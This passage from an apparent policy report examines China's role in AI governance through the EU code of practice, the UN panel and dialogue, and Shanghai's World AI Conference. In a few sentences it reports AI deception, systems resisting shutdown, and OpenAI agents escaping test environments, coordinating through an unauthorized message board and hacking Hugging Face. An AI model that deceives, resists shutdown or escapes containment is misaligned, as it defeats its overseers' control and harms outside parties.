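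The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different conditions for different types of applicant. Model providers needed existing or planned operations in the EU. Campaign groups and rightsholders' organizations needed a physical presence there. Academics and other independent experts needed only relevant expertise, and they took part as individuals rather than for their employers. The call did not exclude anyone by nationality, so a Chinese developer that already offered a model in Europe could apply, as could an academic in China with relevant expertise.

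Model providers had a better position than other participants in drafting the code. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act gives them the leading role and leaves other groups to support the process. Providers attended separate workshops with the chairs in every round. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl, found that fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. Other participants had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves in the large meetings. Both organizations campaign against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous insiders, but the AI Office had publicly announced the separate workshops in its call.

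American influence grew toward the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had received private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The United States was not itself a drafter, but its companies and diplomats could still put pressure on the drafters.

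### Whether China was outside the drafting

None of the chairs or vice-chairs who led the process of writing the code held a post at a Chinese institution. There is much less evidence about ordinary participants, so the common claim that China had no part in the code is well supported only for the leadership.

Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation names about a third of the companies invited to the provider workshops, all of them American or European except Japan's SoftBank. It does not name the other twenty or so. Nemitz and Oueslati do not mention a Chinese participant either, but both were writing about American lobbying and had little reason to look for one.

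The AI Office also invited public bodies "from all over the world" to observe, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which does not name them. CnAISDA could not have observed from the start because it did not exist until February 2025, when the experts were already working on their third draft.

The Commission published a list of participating organizations, which is better than press accounts for checking whether a company or institute took part, but it does not cover academics who joined as individuals. The head of a European writers' association told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had asked for a full list of individual participants and never received it, so she wrote down names as they appeared on her screen. In December 2025 a researcher requested the lists under EU transparency law. Correspondence on the website AsktheEU shows that the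 Commission held a list of all participants and later sent several batches of files. For a later code on marking AI-generated content, the Commission published a participant list with the minutes.

The accounts of the drafting identify no Chinese company, institute or individual, but they do not rule out that one took part. A Chinese academic may well have commented on a draft, but would have done so as an individual expert, with far less influence than OpenAI or Google had in the provider workshops.

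### What the safety and security chapter asks

This chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so most developers can ignore it. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, on grounds such as its number of users, its autonomy or the tools it can use.

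The Act requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, test the models, including by attacking them, protect them against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents. The chapter sets out how to meet these duties. A company first writes a safety and security framework describing how it will manage risk over a model's life. For each model, it identifies the risks, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and compares the result with limits it has set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or withhold the model. It then reports its reasoning to the AI Office, normally before release.

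Every signatory to the code must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. Ministers in Seoul had described the first and third in similar terms, but no summit text puts catastrophic risk as firmly on the agenda as the code does. The code also goes further than the safety institute network in addressing how much risk is acceptable, although it lets each company propose and defend its own limits.

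Lobbying weakened the code's list of risks, though not on catastrophic risk. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained documents in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional concern. The third draft made that change. Civil society groups had good reason to object, but most of the risks that stayed mandatory are catastrophic ones.

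### Who has signed

Any provider of a general-purpose model may sign the code by sending the European Commission a form signed by someone who can bind the company. As of September 2026, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories.

The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

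Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and China's other well-known developers are not on the list of signatories. The list has shrunk from the 26 early signatories that Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 to the 24 that *Regulating AI Agents* counted the following March.

Meta has also refused to sign the code and publicly opposes it, so staying out is not unique to Chinese companies. The Chinese computer maker Lenovo and Meta both signed the EU's separate code on marking AI-generated content, according to a list that the Commission updated in November 2026. That code covers labels on images and text rather than catastrophic risk, and none of the large Chinese model developers had signed it by then.

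A company with little business in Europe has an obvious reason not to sign the code, since signing would invite closer attention from a regulator in return for easier access to a market it hardly uses. But a company that does not sign misses the task force, chaired by the AI Office, where signatories work out how to apply the code consistently. Chinese developers have not signed, so they are absent from those discussions.

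### How the AI Act applies without a signature

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act, which applies to any company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the European market, wherever it is based. Non-signatories have to show by other adequate means that they meet the same duties. Nemitz and Oueslati expect this to be more expensive, because a company must prove that its own methods work as well as those in the code. They also argue that the Commission could make the code the official measure of compliance for all developers by giving it "general validity", a formal step allowed under the Act. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate, but they describe it as a voluntary tool.

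The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the AI Office promised to be patient for the first year with signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Next Web reported in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026) that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their market access, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

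These powers work best against a company that sells access to a model on its own servers, because it has customers and revenue in Europe and can change or withdraw the model. Enforcement is much harder with China's many open-weight models, because anyone can copy the weights, the numerical values that make a model work. Under the AI Office's call, offering a model for direct download counts as placing it on the market. But if the Commission later restricts the model, it cannot recall copies already made, and users can remove the developer's safeguards without telling anyone.

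The Act also exempts developers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption ends if the model presents systemic risk, and the developer then has the same safety duties as OpenAI or Google.

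### An example: a Chinese model offered for download

Suppose a Chinese company that has no European office and has not signed the code releases an open-weight, general-purpose model in October 2026. Because anyone in the EU can download the model, the company is a provider under the AI Act, even if it charges nothing.

Its duties then depend largely on the amount of computation it used. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters the model uses at each step by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. With 40 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

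6 × (40 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^24 operations

An open model trained with about a third of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would be subject only to the lighter duties for open models, and the code's safety and security chapter would not apply, unless the Commission designated the model individually. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold, at 1.8 × 10^25 operations. Its developer would have to notify the AI Office, assess the systemic risks, test and secure the model, and report serious incidents. A foreign developer would also have to appoint a representative in the EU, which the Act does not require for smaller open models.

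The threshold is a rough guide to danger. American export controls give Chinese developers a strong reason to train efficiently, so a capable Chinese model could fall below the threshold. The Commission can correct for this by designating the model, but it would first have to notice the model and gather evidence about it. Even the simple calculation above is hard to check if a developer does not publish its training data or computing budget.

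Suppose the larger model gave useful help with cyberattacks and the company had done no serious testing. The AI Office could download the weights and run its own evaluation. It could also demand information through the company's representative, if the company had appointed one. The Commission could impose a fine, but collecting it from a company with no European assets would be harder. A ban would discourage European businesses from using the model, but copies would remain on private computers and on servers outside the EU.

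The Act would put more direct pressure on European companies that build products on the model. They have their own duties under the Act, and a company that modifies a model heavily enough can become the provider of a new one. But they did not train the original and may know little about how its developer tested it. In practice, the Chinese developer's strongest reason to comply may be to win European customers, such as banks and governments. A developer that publishes weights for prestige or research has much less reason to comply.

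### What Chinese developers have accepted elsewhere

Chinese companies have signed other safety commitments, though none enforced by a regulator. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. By February 2025, MiniMax and 01.AI had also signed, according to MLex (2025). Signatories promised to publish a framework for assessing severe risks and to hold back models that posed intolerable risks. These promises resemble the core requirements of the EU code's safety and security chapter, so at least three Chinese companies have already publicly accepted its basic approach.

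Many more Chinese developers signed the domestic commitments of December 2024, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. The first signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments were among them. The domestic list is therefore the best evidence of what the Chinese industry as a whole will accept.

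Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI produced the most detailed Chinese framework. It uses red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings, and sorts models into green, yellow and red zones by their test results. A European regulator would recognize this approach, but other companies' models do not have to pass the framework's tests before release.

| Commitment | Chinese developers taking part | What it asks on severe risks | Enforcement |
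|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | None of the well-known developers (September 2026) | Assess four named risks, set limits, report to the AI Office | Voluntary, but the underlying duties carry fines |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI | Publish a framework and hold back models that exceed intolerable risk | None |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | Test models and manage their risks | No legal penalty |
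| Shanghai framework, 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Test models against red and yellow lines | None |

### Evidence on compliance

The record on these promises is poor. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were expected to present their frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI signed only days before the summit and could hardly have met that date, but Zhipu AI had had nine months. AI Frontiers found that all three were still behind on their promises later that year. Some Western signatories were late too. The domestic commitments are harder to judge, because a company can say it tests its models without showing anyone the results.

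*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared the transparency of 39 models, 18 of them from companies that had signed the EU code. The signatories did better overall, almost entirely because they documented how customers may use their models. They disclosed no more about training data or computing costs than the other developers did. *MÖVE* suggests that the difference had more to do with business models than with the code, since most of the signatories sell access to their models and need usage policies anyway. The study did not measure whether companies test for catastrophic risk, so a European buyer cannot use it to judge whether a Chinese model from a non-signatory is less safe than an American model from a signatory.

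The Commission can now examine a model from either group, which could provide better evidence. Chinese developers may also get another chance to influence the code, because the AI Office has to review it at least every two years. If the office keeps the 2024 admission rules for a revision, any Chinese company that offers a model in Europe could apply to take part, including in the workshops for providers.

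## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

China has no seat in the safety institute network, and its best-known developers have not signed the EU code of practice. But it takes part in the United Nations by right, as a member state. Like the United States, it has one of the 193 votes in the General Assembly and a veto as a permanent member of the Security Council. In 2025 the General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel, which assesses the evidence on AI, and the UN Global Dialogue, where governments discuss how to govern it. China supports both bodies, while the United States has objected to them.

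### Why China prefers the UN

Chinese officials call the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, and the reason they give most often is that every country has a seat. *AI is not a cake for a small group of people* (Zhang, 2024) reports that China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI. That complaint could fairly apply to the safety institute network, but not to the General Assembly.

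The UN also lets China link AI safety to development. Most member states are developing countries, and many of them worry less about losing control of advanced AI than about never getting access to it. China has worked with these countries for decades through the Group of 77, a bloc that speaks at the UN as "the Group of 77 and China". With Zambia, it also runs a smaller group on AI capacity-building, or helping countries get the computing power, data, skills and institutions they need to use and regulate AI. China's UN ambassador told that group in May that AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy" (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). Over the previous two years, the group had held four open meetings, as well as three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives of member states.

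Beijing also has more selfish reasons. A UN principle of open and equal access to technology is useful to a country under American export controls on advanced chips. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said in July 2026 that digital sovereignty gives countries the right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). That principle protects the market for Chinese models as well as the freedom of smaller countries. The UN also asks little of China. Unlike the European Commission, it cannot demand a company's safety records or fine the company for not keeping them.

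China may still be sincere about safety. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council in September 2025 that countries must keep AI secure and controllable, and that the Council had a duty to help manage the risks, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. But it is easier to accept oversight in principle than to propose it, and these Chinese statements are much more specific about workshops and access than about inspections or limits on dangerous models. The UN is also not China's only channel, since Beijing is setting up WAICO, its own international AI organization.

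### The two resolutions of 2024

The United States and China began by supporting each other's proposals. The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems that would also help countries develop. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on March 21, 2024, backed by more than 120 other states, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China co-sponsored it, as ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports.

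China led the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted unanimously on July 1. It called for helping developing countries so that they would not fall further behind, and for a "free, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment for AI. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it, according to Razdan of the South China Morning Post. Fu told reporters that the two resolutions complemented each other because the American one was "more general" and the Chinese one concentrated on capacity-building. According to Fortune (2024), he said he was "very appreciative" of the American role and eager for closer cooperation.

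This support committed both governments to little, since neither resolution is binding. China's resolution covers only the non-military domain, and co-sponsoring it did not oblige the United States to relax its chip controls. Less than six weeks before the Assembly adopted that resolution, ministers in Seoul had issued their statement on weapons and loss of human control without China's signature. The two countries could therefore agree on a text about sharing AI's benefits, but not on one about its most severe risks.

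### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus on August 26, 2025, in a single resolution, 79/325. The United States let the resolution pass, although at the same meeting it demanded a recorded vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. American policy on the AI bodies hardened within a month. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who later spoke in New Delhi, told the Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports.

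The panel has 40 members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and the General Assembly appointed them. Minkara, of the UN's information center in Washington, writes that they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, so a government cannot instruct its citizen on the panel or withdraw them in protest, and little can be inferred about a government from a member's nationality. The members include Martha Palmer of the United States and Jian Wang of China. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

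The General Assembly usually makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States requested one on the 40-member scientific panel on February 12, 2026. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China voted in favor, as did Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the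 impact of artificial intelligence*.

The panel reviews research and has no power to regulate, so the American charge of overreach does not fit it very well. The charge makes more sense as a warning about what might follow, because a government that accepts a UN body's account of the risks will find it harder to refuse to discuss remedies at the UN.

Other countries worried more narrowly about whether the panel's members would be independent. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member, who it said helped run a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and settling disagreements. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. If the panel followed that advice closely,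 it would have less time for catastrophic risk.

### What the panel has published on catastrophic risk

So far the panel has paid considerable attention to catastrophic risk. It released its *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, 2026) on July 1, less than five months after its members were appointed, and plans a first comprehensive report for 2027. In its press release, the United Nations (2026) said that current safeguards could not keep pace with what AI systems can do. Bengio said there was growing evidence of deceptive behavior by AI, and that "science currently cannot guarantee" that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or in the hands of malicious users (Business Standard, 2026). The panel also found that some systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, according to Rudaw (2026),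 a Kurdish news outlet.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the rest of the panel's report. The length of software task that AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. The panel also covered jobs, human rights, the environment and the effect of flattering chatbots on mental health, among many other subjects.

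In September the panel followed with a short brief on AI agents and the risk that they act against their developers' intentions. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments that July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A safety institute might produce a similar document, but every government received this one on the same terms, so officials in Beijing and Washington can now start from the same description of a serious loss-of-control incident at an American company.

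The panel's mandate is neutral on policy, and its co-chairs made no recommendations in July because they thought advice would politicize the evidence. The panel also does not test models. It relies on published research and what companies choose to disclose, which matters because control of the most advanced systems is highly concentrated. According to the panel, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent.

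### The UN Global Dialogue

Governments are supposed to take up the policy questions in the UN Global Dialogue. Its mandate is to discuss international cooperation, share good practice, and help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to closing digital divides, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The mandate does not require participants to negotiate an agreement.

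The Dialogue also leaves out military uses of AI. When the General Assembly launched it in September 2025, delegates discussed social, economic and scientific questions, although the Security Council had debated AI and warfare the day before. Diplomats discuss military AI in a separate UN process, where China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, set out his government's position in June 2026, according to Fudan University (2026). This separation makes it easier for governments to join the Dialogue, because they don't have to discuss their own weapons there, but it also excludes some of the subjects on which the United States and China fear each other most. Civilian and military uses are also hard to separate when discussing catastrophic risk, since an AI system that can break into a hospital's network can also break into an army's.

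The Dialogue's first full meeting took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The four themes were safe, secure and trustworthy AI; human rights and human oversight; AI's opportunities; and the divide between countries that have AI and those that do not. Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system to govern AI, and he renewed his appeal for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue is limited to civilian AI.

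In the session on bridging AI divides, China's Geneva ambassador, Jia, called for the UN to remain the main channel and to focus on capacity-building, according to remarks published by China's foreign ministry. He also invited everyone to the World AI Conference in Shanghai later that month. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. Tanner and colleagues report that she spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty, and they describe the US participation as working-level. By these accounts, the two speakers addressed different subjects, and neither gave much attention to catastrophic risk.

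Their priorities were common among governments. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organizers collected before the meeting, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups, which included companies, academics and campaigners, put safety first. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the discussion. CADE lists its recurring themes as AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, child protection, and international cooperation. Severe risks from frontier AI are not on that list. People who discussed the meeting with Tanner and colleagues had mixed but mostly positive views. More than one thought it was the first real chance for poorer countries to influence how the world governs AI, while others found the discussion too abstract.

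### AI at the General Assembly in September 2026

When leaders gathered in New York two months later, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the annual debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with climate change and inequality. He asked governments to work toward a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

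President Trump rejected the idea on September 22, telling the General Assembly that his government "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, which he called "super intelligence" (China Daily, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, but added that his government would watch the technology closely. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil took nearly the opposite view, accusing technology companies of racing without ethics and bypassing the UN and its panel. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted every region to develop its own AI and be able to audit the models it uses. Gold argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with Xi Jinping. The February vote on the panel supports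 her description of the White House as isolated. But isolation hurts the United States less on AI than on most subjects, because the companies that other governments want to influence are largely American.

The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France called the meeting and argued that the subject belonged there because AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. Both governments took part as permanent members, and catastrophic risk was formally on the agenda. No summit after Bletchley Park had combined their participation with a formal discussion of catastrophic risk in a session whose official outcome or record they shared.

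Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what four outside experts asked for when they briefed the Council. Bengio called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn one another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested methods for countries to check one another's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which the OpenAI agents had hacked, wanted developers to hand over full records of what their agents had done, and warned against frightening people with science fiction.

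*China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief the Council. However, Xinhua named neither among the speakers, and BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) counted executives from only three companies, which matches the three American ones. Chinese developers therefore apparently did not brief the Council, which heard a great deal about loss of control from American developers.

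Fu, speaking for China, criticized exclusive "small circles" in technology and defended each country's right to choose its own AI products, as Chinese diplomats usually do. He then went further than Jia had in Geneva. *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a brief from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Fu wanted governments to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with risks from AI itself as well as its misuse. He said humans must keep the final decision over military AI.

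Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), he also said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to rest on consensus. China's ambassador, Fu, was closer than Kratsios to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic on cooperation over accidents. But Fu did not say what a cross-border mechanism would require of China, and the executives had no authority to offer one on behalf of the US government.

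### Whether the UN widens engagement

China is a full participant in the UN and does not need to ask ten other governments for observer status there, which supports the view that the UN has widened engagement. The two governments' use of that access has been less encouraging.

| Date | UN decision or meeting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution on trustworthy AI | Led it | Co-sponsored it |
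| July 2024 | Resolution on capacity-building | Co-sponsored it | Led it |
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and Dialogue | Allowed consensus | Allowed consensus |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel | Voted against | Voted in favor |
| July 2026 | Geneva Dialogue | Sent a White House adviser, who spoke on adoption and growth | Ambassador spoke on capacity-building and digital sovereignty |
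| September 2026 | Security Council meeting on frontier AI | Warned against global governance | Asked for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation |

American support fell away just as the UN began to deal with catastrophic risk directly. In 2024 the United States and China could agree because the subject was broad and the text committed them to little. By 2026 the panel was describing AI agents that had escaped from a test, and the Security Council was hearing about biological weapons, but the United States no longer accepted that the UN should lead on the subject.

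China's position also weakens the case for the UN, though less obviously. Its diplomats keep raising access, sovereignty and capacity-building, and a UN process that follows the majority of its members will probably focus on the same subjects. They are serious issues, and a country without engineers or computing power can do little about dangerous AI. But China could get everything it asked for in Geneva without ever discussing with the United States how to stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

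One reply is that scientific assessment does not need American approval. The United States voted against the panel's members, and the panel published its report anyway. The panel also kept American expertise, because Palmer serves as an individual and the Assembly appointed her over her own government's objection. American executives briefed the Security Council the day after their president dismissed the kind of oversight they were asking for. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the briefing and the president's dismissal as a clash. A Chinese official who wanted to know what American developers fear would probably have learned more from that week in New York than from any text the two governments could have agreed on.

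This reply is convincing about knowledge, because scientists and officials in both countries can use the panel's evidence if it is good, whatever the US government thinks of the UN. It is much less convincing about commitments. General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations, which the United States can ignore, and either the United States or China can veto anything stronger in the Security Council. So the UN can't place binding limits on frontier developers unless both governments want them. The panel's evidence would also suffer if American companies followed their government's lead and stopped sharing what they know, since most of the relevant systems are theirs.

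Participants in a July 2026 discussion organized by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular issues, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident. One participant thought the UN could at best coordinate work that others were already doing. The September meetings mostly confirmed these doubts. The only practical step the two governments took that week was a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents, made outside the UN. Brookings (2026) argues that reducing AI risks will take both bilateral and global cooperation, and the incident deal illustrates why. Two governments can agree quickly on whom to call, but an AI agent that escapes in California or Hangzhou may do its damage in a third country outside the deal.

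The UN could bring such an arrangement to all other countries, but it may not have long to do so. The next session of the Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet provided for another. A majority of members appointed the panel without American consent and could extend the Dialogue the same way, but they could not make the United States send anyone with the authority to negotiate.

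## The World AI Conference and the cooperation organization China proposed

Chinese government departments and the city of Shanghai have jointly hosted the World AI Conference since 2018. China chooses the guests and subjects there, whereas at the United Nations it shares the agenda with 192 other countries. Much of the conference is a trade fair for robots, chips and models, but Beijing has increasingly used it for diplomacy. At the July 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang launched China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement.

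### Who comes to Shanghai

AI Frontiers described the World AI Conference before 2025 as almost exclusively domestic, and reported a larger group of international visitors that summer. The foreign officials at Li's speech came mostly from developing countries, according to a Bloomberg article that the blog Climateer Investing reposted as *China Vies to Unseat US in Fight for $4.8 Trillion AI Market* (2025). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned that people could lose control of AI, also spoke at the conference, and Chinese and Western scientists held an IDAIS meeting in the city at about the same time.

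The 2026 conference, held from July 17 to 20, was much grander. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote for the first time, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of Kazakhstan also spoke. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, and 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers. Vice-mayor Chen Jie called the conference "China's first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026).

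Foreign attendance clearly grew, but the city's figures mix countries with organizations and omit the speakers' nationalities, so they are poor evidence of Western interest. Accounts from people who attended are better evidence. CnAISDA's evening meeting drew American and British delegates, and Paul Triolo, an Asia Society analyst, spoke on a panel about international cooperation. He described a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American self-regulatory organization for AI that other countries might later adopt. Graylin and colleagues name no serving American official or speaker from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in their account of the safety sessions. Some may have attended unnoticed, but the Americans known to have discussed safety in Shanghai did so as individual experts.

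### What the conference discussed on safety

In 2025 most of the discussion of frontier risk took place on CnAISDA's panels. AI Frontiers wrote that many people in the audience seemed to be hearing about subjects such as the risks of AI agents for the first time. But it described frontier safety as a lower priority than development and economic growth, both in Chinese diplomacy and within China.

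A year later, safety was one of the main themes of Xi's own speech. He called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, noted that he distinguished risks internal to AI systems from external ones, which is close to the Western distinction between loss of control and misuse. A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". Chatham House was more skeptical about Xi's reference to human control, which it argued effectively means control by Communist Party bodies in China, such as the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

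The technical sessions were more specific. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a system for testing models and agents throughout their development and use. It tests what a model can do, whether it is safe, how it behaves as an agent and how it uses tools. Triolo considered this a developer's view of safety, because Zhou treated safety as part of engineering and said little about regulation.

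Alvin Wang Graylin thought the most practical idea of the week came from a session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence. It draws on private international law, which lets courts handle cases involving several countries whose laws differ. Each government would keep its own AI rules, but all would agree on a common classification of incidents, a standard format for reporting them and thresholds for deciding which ones are urgent. Governments could also share tests and recognize one another's results. An American and a Chinese regulator might then disagree about what a developer should have done, but both would understand a report that an AI agent had escaped from its test environment.

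The precedent cited was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies while remaining adversaries. Several people Graylin met also suggested, unprompted, an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the UN.

They were less hopeful about Washington. Many doubted that the United States would honor an agreement, and some complained that AI diplomacy had no figure like Henry Kissinger whom both governments trusted. Developers told Graylin that American chip controls make safety worse, because a lab short of computing power is more likely to cut back on testing. The developers have an interest in looser controls and might just as easily use extra chips to train larger models, but testing does compete with training for the same machines.

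Graylin came away thinking that Chinese regulators would not take up proposals about loss of control. He expected more interest in stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Xi's speech is a reason to doubt Graylin's view on loss of control, but working to prevent such attacks would suit both governments even if Graylin is wrong about the regulators.

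### From the Action Plan to a new organization

Li launched the Global AI Governance Action Plan while the Trump administration was promoting its own AI Action Plan. AI Frontiers described the two as competing visions, with the Chinese plan emphasizing international collaboration and helping many countries build AI capacity. One of its principles is to help the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". In his launch speech, Li also warned of an AI "monopoly". Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that he presented WAICO as an organization in which every country could have a seat, regardless of wealth.

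Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders at the APEC meeting in South Korea that November, and by June 2026 China was speeding up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On July 16, the day before the conference opened, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement on China's behalf. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the other signatories. Guterres also attended the ceremony.

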